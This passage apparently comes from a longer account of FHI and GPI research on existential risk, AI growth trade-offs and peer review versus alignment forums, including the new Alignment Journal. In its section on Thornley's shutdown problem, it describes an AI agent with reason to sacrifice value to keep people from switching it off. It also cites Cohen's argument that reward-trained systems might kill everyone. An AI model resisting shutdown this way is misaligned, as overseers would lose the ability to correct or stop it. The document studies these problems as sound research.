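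Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argued that the first belief weakens the case for the second, because humanity is unlikely to have a long future if the risk stays high every century.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has value *v*, and the risk of extinction in each century is *r*. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the next one too is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

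*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, this comes to 4*v*, or four centuries' worth of value. Suppose we cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The chance of survival rises to 82%. Survivors get this century's value plus an expected 4*v* afterwards, so the future is worth 0.82 × 5*v* = 4.1*v*, a gain of 0.1*v*.

In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains *fv*, whatever the value of *r*. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the future that the removal protects, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating the risk for a century would gain only *v*. If ten billion people live in each century, a 10% cut is still worth about a billion lives, but that is far below the figures in Bostrom's arithmetic, and whether it beats other good causes depends on what it costs.

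Assuming that later centuries are better does not change the result much. If the value of each century grows linearly (*v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on), the same cut adds 0.5*v*. If it grows with the square of the number of centuries, the cut adds 4.5*v*.

The obvious reply is that the risk won't stay at 20%. Toby Ord and others think humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it gets through. If the risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 more centuries if it survived this one. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would then be worth about 200*v*, or 2,000 times as much as before.

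Thorstad accepted that this would rescue the argument, but only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is extremely low. If the dangerous period lasts for 20 centuries, including this one, the gain shrinks from 200*v* to about 3*v*, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety. He examined several reasons to expect a lasting fall in risk, such as growing wisdom and the settlement of space, and found them unconvincing.

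People who worry mostly about AI can also reply that a superintelligent system with good aims might be able to suppress nearly every other danger, so getting AI right could lower the risk quickly and permanently. The argument only works if AI becomes extraordinarily powerful, which Thorstad also doubted.

### Thorstad on the singularity

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Thorstad questioned the idea that AI systems able to improve themselves will soon far surpass human intelligence. He thought that such a striking claim needed strong evidence and that its defenders, including Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, had not supplied it.

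One of his main reasons was that good ideas get harder to find. He cited economists' finding that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Self-improvement could also stall if one stage couldn't be sped up or if physical resources ran short. And exponential growth in computing power had often produced much slower growth in what computers could do.

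But AI progress could speed up despite diminishing returns, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Human researchers can't copy themselves, whereas every improvement in AI software can provide more or better AI researchers to work on the next one. Roughly, if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, progress speeds up even as ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson thought the returns could well be that high, though the estimates are rough. Thorstad's evidence about chips comes from decades when humans did the research, so it is a poor guide to what happens once AI does most of it.

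### Economists on growth and extinction

GPI's economists and affiliates asked how much risk a society should accept for faster growth. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, addressed this question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024). In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it is used. Society can stop using it at any time, which ends both the extra growth and the risk.

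Another year of AI is worthwhile if the extra consumption outweighs the added risk of death. With these numbers, society should continue using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% extra consumption divided by a 1% risk of death). Jones put the current ratio for the United States at about six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they already have plenty to consume and would rather stay alive to enjoy it.

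The best time to stop depends on how quickly the benefits of extra consumption diminish. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should use AI for 40 years. People would then be about 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction along the way would be about one in three. If the benefits diminish somewhat faster, at a rate economists consider normal, society should stop after about four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the risk would have been about 4%. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should not start in either case, because the threshold would be five and a year of life is already worth six.

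Jones chose these growth rates and risks as illustrations, so the results are not forecasts. But they show that a fairly technical assumption about wellbeing can matter as much as the size of the risk. In a fuller version of the model, AI also helps people live longer. If it halved the death rate, even fairly cautious people might accept a one-off extinction risk of about a quarter or more, because both the risk and the benefit would be counted in lives.

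The simple version gives no weight to future generations, so its case for caution does not depend on longtermism. In their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to people alive today, justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes.

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, is more favourable to rapid progress. In their model, a society can give up some consumption to make its technology safer, and it becomes more willing to do so as it gets richer. Risk therefore rises and then falls. Faster growth may increase the danger for a while, but it can lower the total risk by getting society through the dangerous stage sooner. The result weakens if governments respond badly or if the speed of development is itself a major source of danger, as many people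 fear it is with AI. Thorstad had criticised arguments that the period of danger is temporary, including one in an earlier version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone and posted in 2020. GPI still listed the joint paper as a working paper when the institute closed.

### AI, outreach and closure

GPI's journal papers on AI risk itself came late. The earliest item listed under AI risk in its philosophy list is Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2023). Some people had argued that advanced AI would act as if maximising expected utility, because otherwise others could lead it through a series of trades certain to leave it worse off. Bales argued that this reasoning fails. By 2025, the list had 13 items on AI risk, six of them in journals. They included Thornley's work on AI systems that do not resist being shut down. A separate group of papers was about whether AI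 systems could be conscious.

GPI had paid some attention to AI before then, since it was already one of Shivani's options in 2019. But Eva Vivalt, a development economist on leave from the University of Toronto, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that the institute was still "looking into" whether it could contribute to the subject. She also wanted more empirical research and a move into psychology.

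GPI put a lot of effort into drawing in other academics. It ran 20 workshops over its lifetime. The three it held online in 2020–21 attracted 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside the institute, and 48 of them presented research. That summer, 26 early-career researchers took part in a four-week programme. GPI also trained economics graduates before their doctorates. Its closing page lists 14 placements for them, including two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics and others at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT.

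It is harder to tell how much research this effort produced. Jones gave GPI's annual economics lecture in 2020–21, became an affiliate and then published *The A.I. Dilemma*. The strategy may have led to that paper, but Jones had written about the trade-off between growth and safety in *Life and Growth* (2016), before GPI existed, and might have written the later paper anyway.

GPI closed at the end of July 2025. On its closing page, it gave no reason but said that interested researchers would continue many threads of its work.

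## Journals compared with LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum

The forums grew partly out of FHI. Overcoming Bias, which FHI helped start in 2006, began as a group blog about rationality and the future. Sandberg recounts that it later became the personal blog of Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, and that LessWrong grew out of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, launched LessWrong in 2009, the year after he spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks. Many of the same people wrote for both journals and forums, so they were often choosing where to publish a particular piece of work.

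The Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018 after a few months of testing and replaced an older site for technical work, according to the EA Forum's short history, *AI Alignment Forum*. The LessWrong team built it and wrote in their launch announcement that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They chose a website because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ* later gave similar reasons, including immediate publication and ratings by many readers.

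This stretches the meaning of peer review, since nobody has to assess a post before it appears. But the Alignment Forum controlled who could post. It began with 50 to 100 members, mostly researchers at places like FHI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and their collaborators. Each post was also copied to LessWrong, where everyone else could comment. Members could promote good contributions from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum.

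The forum's review was not clearly more comprehensive than a journal's. Before the launch, 34 of the invited testers together expected to write about one post and three comments a day. At that rate, the average post would get about three comments, not many more than the two reports a journal usually asks for, and commenters did not have to read the whole post.

### The same ideas in both places

Elliott Thornley's work on the *shutdown problem* appeared in forum posts, working papers and, in 2024, the journal *Philosophical Studies*. The problem is how to design an AI agent that does its job well but lets people switch it off. An agent that cares about outcomes will usually care whether it is switched off, because that affects what it can achieve. Suppose an agent expects to produce 10 units of whatever it values if it keeps running, but only 4 if someone shuts it down early. It has a reason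 to sacrifice up to 6 units to keep people away from the switch. If its designers make shutdown more attractive than running, it has a reason to get itself switched off.

Making the two outcomes exactly equal in value doesn't help much, because one extra unit for staying on would make the agent prefer that outcome. Thornley proposes giving the agent *incomplete preferences*, so that it doesn't prefer either a longer or a shorter run, but doesn't regard them as exactly equal either. Someone torn between law and medicine, for example, will probably still be torn if the law firm offers another £100 a year. An agent with such preferences would have no reason to give anything up to change when it is shut down. It could still do useful work, because it would prefer 10 units to 9 in two runs of the same length.

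The journal article concentrates on theorems about why the problem is hard, which a philosopher can check without knowing how to train an AI system. Evaluating the remedy also requires people who know how to train one, because the remedy fails if training can't produce the preferences it requires or if they disappear as the system learns. Thornley therefore had good reason to publish for both audiences.

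Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at FHI, was less happy with the response on the forums. He had published a paper at a leading conference on AI theory about an agent that works with a human mentor. The paper proved that if one setting is high enough, the agent will not aim to kill everyone but will still perform at least as well as a human. Cohen thought most AI safety researchers would have been astonished to see such a theorem in the academic literature, and he complained about their lack of interest. At the time, the Alignment Forum post about the paper had only 22 upvotes and one comment.

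His complaint drew a detailed reply from a reader who had put another of his papers on a syllabus. The reader thought that the proof relied on demanding assumptions and that the paper showed how writing theory for referees can go wrong, because authors assume whatever makes the problem tractable and their results then apply less to real systems. Another commenter pointed out that the paper at least stated its assumptions, whereas most work leaves similarly strong ones unstated. Cohen replied that the reader had misunderstood one of the assumptions, since the theorem required no special knowledge from the mentor, who "could be a two-year-old or a corpse".

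The reader stood by his comment but added a note that Cohen disputed the point. Cohen was baffled that the comment had received so many upvotes, since he thought anyone could check that it was wrong. A journal's editor could have asked a third expert to decide. The reader conceded that very few people in the community had the background to follow the paper, which probably explains the silence better than hostility to academic work does.

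### The case for peer review

Cohen made this complaint in an EA Forum post after the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. He urged effective altruists to trust their own community much less, and called peer review at prestigious venues the best institution anyone has invented for finding the truth together.

Cohen argued mainly from the experience of other communities, not from how referees work. Many communities have wanted a reliable way to separate sound claims from unsound ones, and nearly every academic discipline has settled on peer review, which governments also rely on. He thought a small group of clever people should not expect to design a better system from first principles, because designing institutions depends heavily on experience and other people have much more of it.

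The spread of peer review is some evidence that it works, but it might have spread even if it were mediocre at finding the truth, because universities also use journals to decide whom to hire and promote. Cohen partly answered this objection by pointing out that academics who seek status through peer review also grant status to work that has passed it, which would make little sense if referees couldn't tell good work from bad.

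Cohen also used the term "peer review" broadly enough to include physicists' eventual acceptance of general relativity, even though Einstein's papers did not go through referees. This makes his claim easier to defend but weakens it as an argument against forums, since a forum where all the relevant experts took part might qualify. Cohen thought existing forums fell well short. Their commenters mostly weren't experts and couldn't stop a post from appearing, so authors took them less seriously. If an argument ran to six layers of replies, almost nobody read it and the post stayed up.

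Cohen thought researchers should look to the forums for claims that would matter a great deal if true, then try to turn them into papers that outside referees could assess. He thought policymakers, funders and journalists should rely on the refereed work. He accepted that this rule, though usually a good one, would sometimes fail. A president who came across LessWrong before *Superintelligence* was published, and followed the rule by not basing policy on the site, would have made an unfortunate mistake.

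One of Cohen's examples was about how AI systems learn. He had argued in a refereed article that sufficiently advanced systems trained by reward would, under certain conditions, very likely kill everyone. He knew of no refereed article or academic book that made the same case about systems trained to imitate people, yet AI safety researchers had come to accept that claim, which he thought was probably false. He could also point to the article when people said that ordinary referees would never take extinction seriously, though one acceptance doesn't show how many similar papers referees have rejected.

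David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism within GPI, made a more conventional case for peer review on his blog in 2023. He particularly stressed anonymity and the power to refuse publication. Open Philanthropy had paid outside experts to review some of its reports, but Thorstad had never heard of a report being scrapped after a bad review. The reviewers had good reasons to be gentle, because the authors knew who they were and they might want to work with Open Philanthropy again.

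Thorstad also cited evidence on peer review. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that, among projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2005, those with better scores from reviewers produced more publications and citations. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna found that papers submitted to four top economics journals later attracted more citations when referees had recommended them more strongly. In a survey by Mark Ware, 89% of researchers said that peer review had improved their last published paper.

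None of this evidence compares referees with forum readers. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether it is right, and the people in Ware's survey had made their careers in the system they were judging. The economics study does suggest that referees can identify papers that other academics will use. That matters a lot to an institute like GPI, which wanted academics to take up its questions, but much less to someone who only wants to know whether an argument about AI is sound.

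Thorstad also thought that scholars would stop reading effective altruists who made basic mistakes about the scholars' fields and reached alarming conclusions with great confidence. Refereed work would at least give sceptics a reason to read it. He applied the same standard to his own writing. He spent about four hours on a blog post and about four months on a paper, and he told readers that they would learn more about peer review from academic papers than from his blog.

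### What forum readers check

Some people who ran and used the Alignment Forum also wanted better review. LessWrong holds an annual review in which users vote on older posts and write assessments of them. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, one of the site's developers asked alignment researchers to try using the annual review for their field. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021.

The developer had named Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, as someone who wanted more review, but Shah was not very hopeful about it. He had often complained that work in the field was confused or stated its points without arguing for them, but he expected the reviewers to be no better than the authors. In his experience, comments on the two sites rarely dealt with the details of a post, and the typical commenter didn't know enough about machine learning to judge a technical paper. He predicted that reviewers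 would return to old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

Another user replied that a reviewer only has to make different mistakes from the author, not be better than them. Shah agreed that he had overstated his case, though he still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. Shah's comments are one experienced reader's impressions, and nobody in the discussion had counted how often comments found real errors, but they fit what happened to Cohen's paper.

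Forum posts may get more expert scrutiny than the comments suggest. Shah regularly gave authors feedback in private. He estimated that doing it in public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. Another participant pointed out that people sometimes check a draft in detail in a shared document before it is posted. Readers can't tell which posts have been checked this way, but they at least know that somebody has checked a paper accepted by a journal.

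### Delay and the wrong referees

The most obvious objection to journals is that they are slow. GPI's papers could take two or three years to go from working paper to print. Owen Cotton-Barratt, formerly of FHI, published *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) on the website and newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. He argued that AI agents are well suited to designing and running alignment experiments, and that people should think separately about automating the more theoretical work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Advice like this could be out of date before a philosophy journal printed it.

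Cohen had little sympathy with complaints about delay. He argued that careful checking takes experts' time under any system. This is a fair point, but much of the delay at a journal is time when nobody is reading the paper.

Referees may also be poorly suited to judging alignment research. The Alignment Journal argued in its plans that people at traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature or the problems behind it. Machine learning conferences are faster, but their reviewers are rushed and tend to favour short-term gains in AI capabilities over long-term understanding. Authors therefore have a reason to choose questions that such referees are more likely to accept. GPI had faced a version of this problem when it worried about becoming too "ivory-tower".

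*Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), an account of an early attempt to bring academics and alignment researchers together, describes mistrust on both sides. Some academics thought alignment researchers were sloppy, ignored earlier work and reinvented what others already knew. Some alignment researchers thought academics were slow, cared too much about credentials and avoided the hard problems. The organisers found a good deal of truth in both sets of complaints.

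### A journal for alignment research

ILIAD is a series of conferences on the theory of alignment. The first, in 2024, had about 120 attendees, and its organisers decided to publish refereed proceedings. The first issue, of nine papers, took more than eight months, which the organisers called "silly". They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, chosen at random, so the reviewers, though sympathetic, often had to judge work outside their expertise.

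For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, with another $100 for the reviewer who wrote a public summary of the paper. This cost about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors after the conference. The organisers couldn't tell how much of the early speed was due to the money and how much to the conference deadline.

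Their next project was a permanent journal. The plans of the Alignment Journal included a sample pay scale for reviews, with a nominal deadline of four weeks:

| Part of the payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Basic fee | $100, plus $20 per page |
| Excellent review | Doubles the basic fee |
| Early delivery | $100 for each week before the deadline |
| Writing the public summary | $300 |

A reviewer would earn $600 for an ordinary review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early, and $1,500 for an excellent one delivered two weeks early if they also wrote the summary. The organisers thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable because they estimated that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

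Payment may lead reviewers who would have helped out of goodwill to treat the work as a transaction, and it might lead editors to favour their friends. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money. The organisers said they would change or drop the scheme if it had bad effects.

A journal's referees may spend days on a paper, but readers normally learn only that the journal accepted it. The new system's public summary, called a *reviewer abstract*, is meant to fix this. In it, one reviewer explains what the paper adds, where it is weak and who should read it. The authors can ask for changes, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree with the reviewer and editors on the wording.

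One of the ODYSSEY papers, by Abram Demski, shows how this can work for an idea that began online. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* on LessWrong. Roughly, an agent should act on the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Demski's paper considers whether an agent that follows this theory would ever want to replace it with another. According to Demski, the first published proofs that it would not came out only in 2025 and needed strong assumptions. He offered a new approach to the question.

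In the reviewer abstract, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann wrote that the paper's most important contribution might be its definition of a fair decision problem, one that penalises an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He warned that the mathematics was dense, that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising proofs might be disappointed. An outsider could learn more from this abstract than from a count of upvotes or from knowing only that the paper was accepted.

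The new Alignment Journal won't suit everything FHI and GPI published. Under its editorial policy, papers should make claims that would still matter if any one AI model or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. Thornley's theorems about shutdown would fit well. The journal probably won't suit papers on AI governance or AI's effects on society, at least at first, and these made up a large part of FHI's later work. Publishing in a new journal also brings little prestige to a young philosopher who needs a permanent job, though this one's eight senior editors include academics at MIT and Stanford.

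The Alignment Journal started by inviting selected authors and opened to everyone on 22 October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal*. Around that time, its home page listed no published papers and four under review, two of which did not yet have a reviewer.
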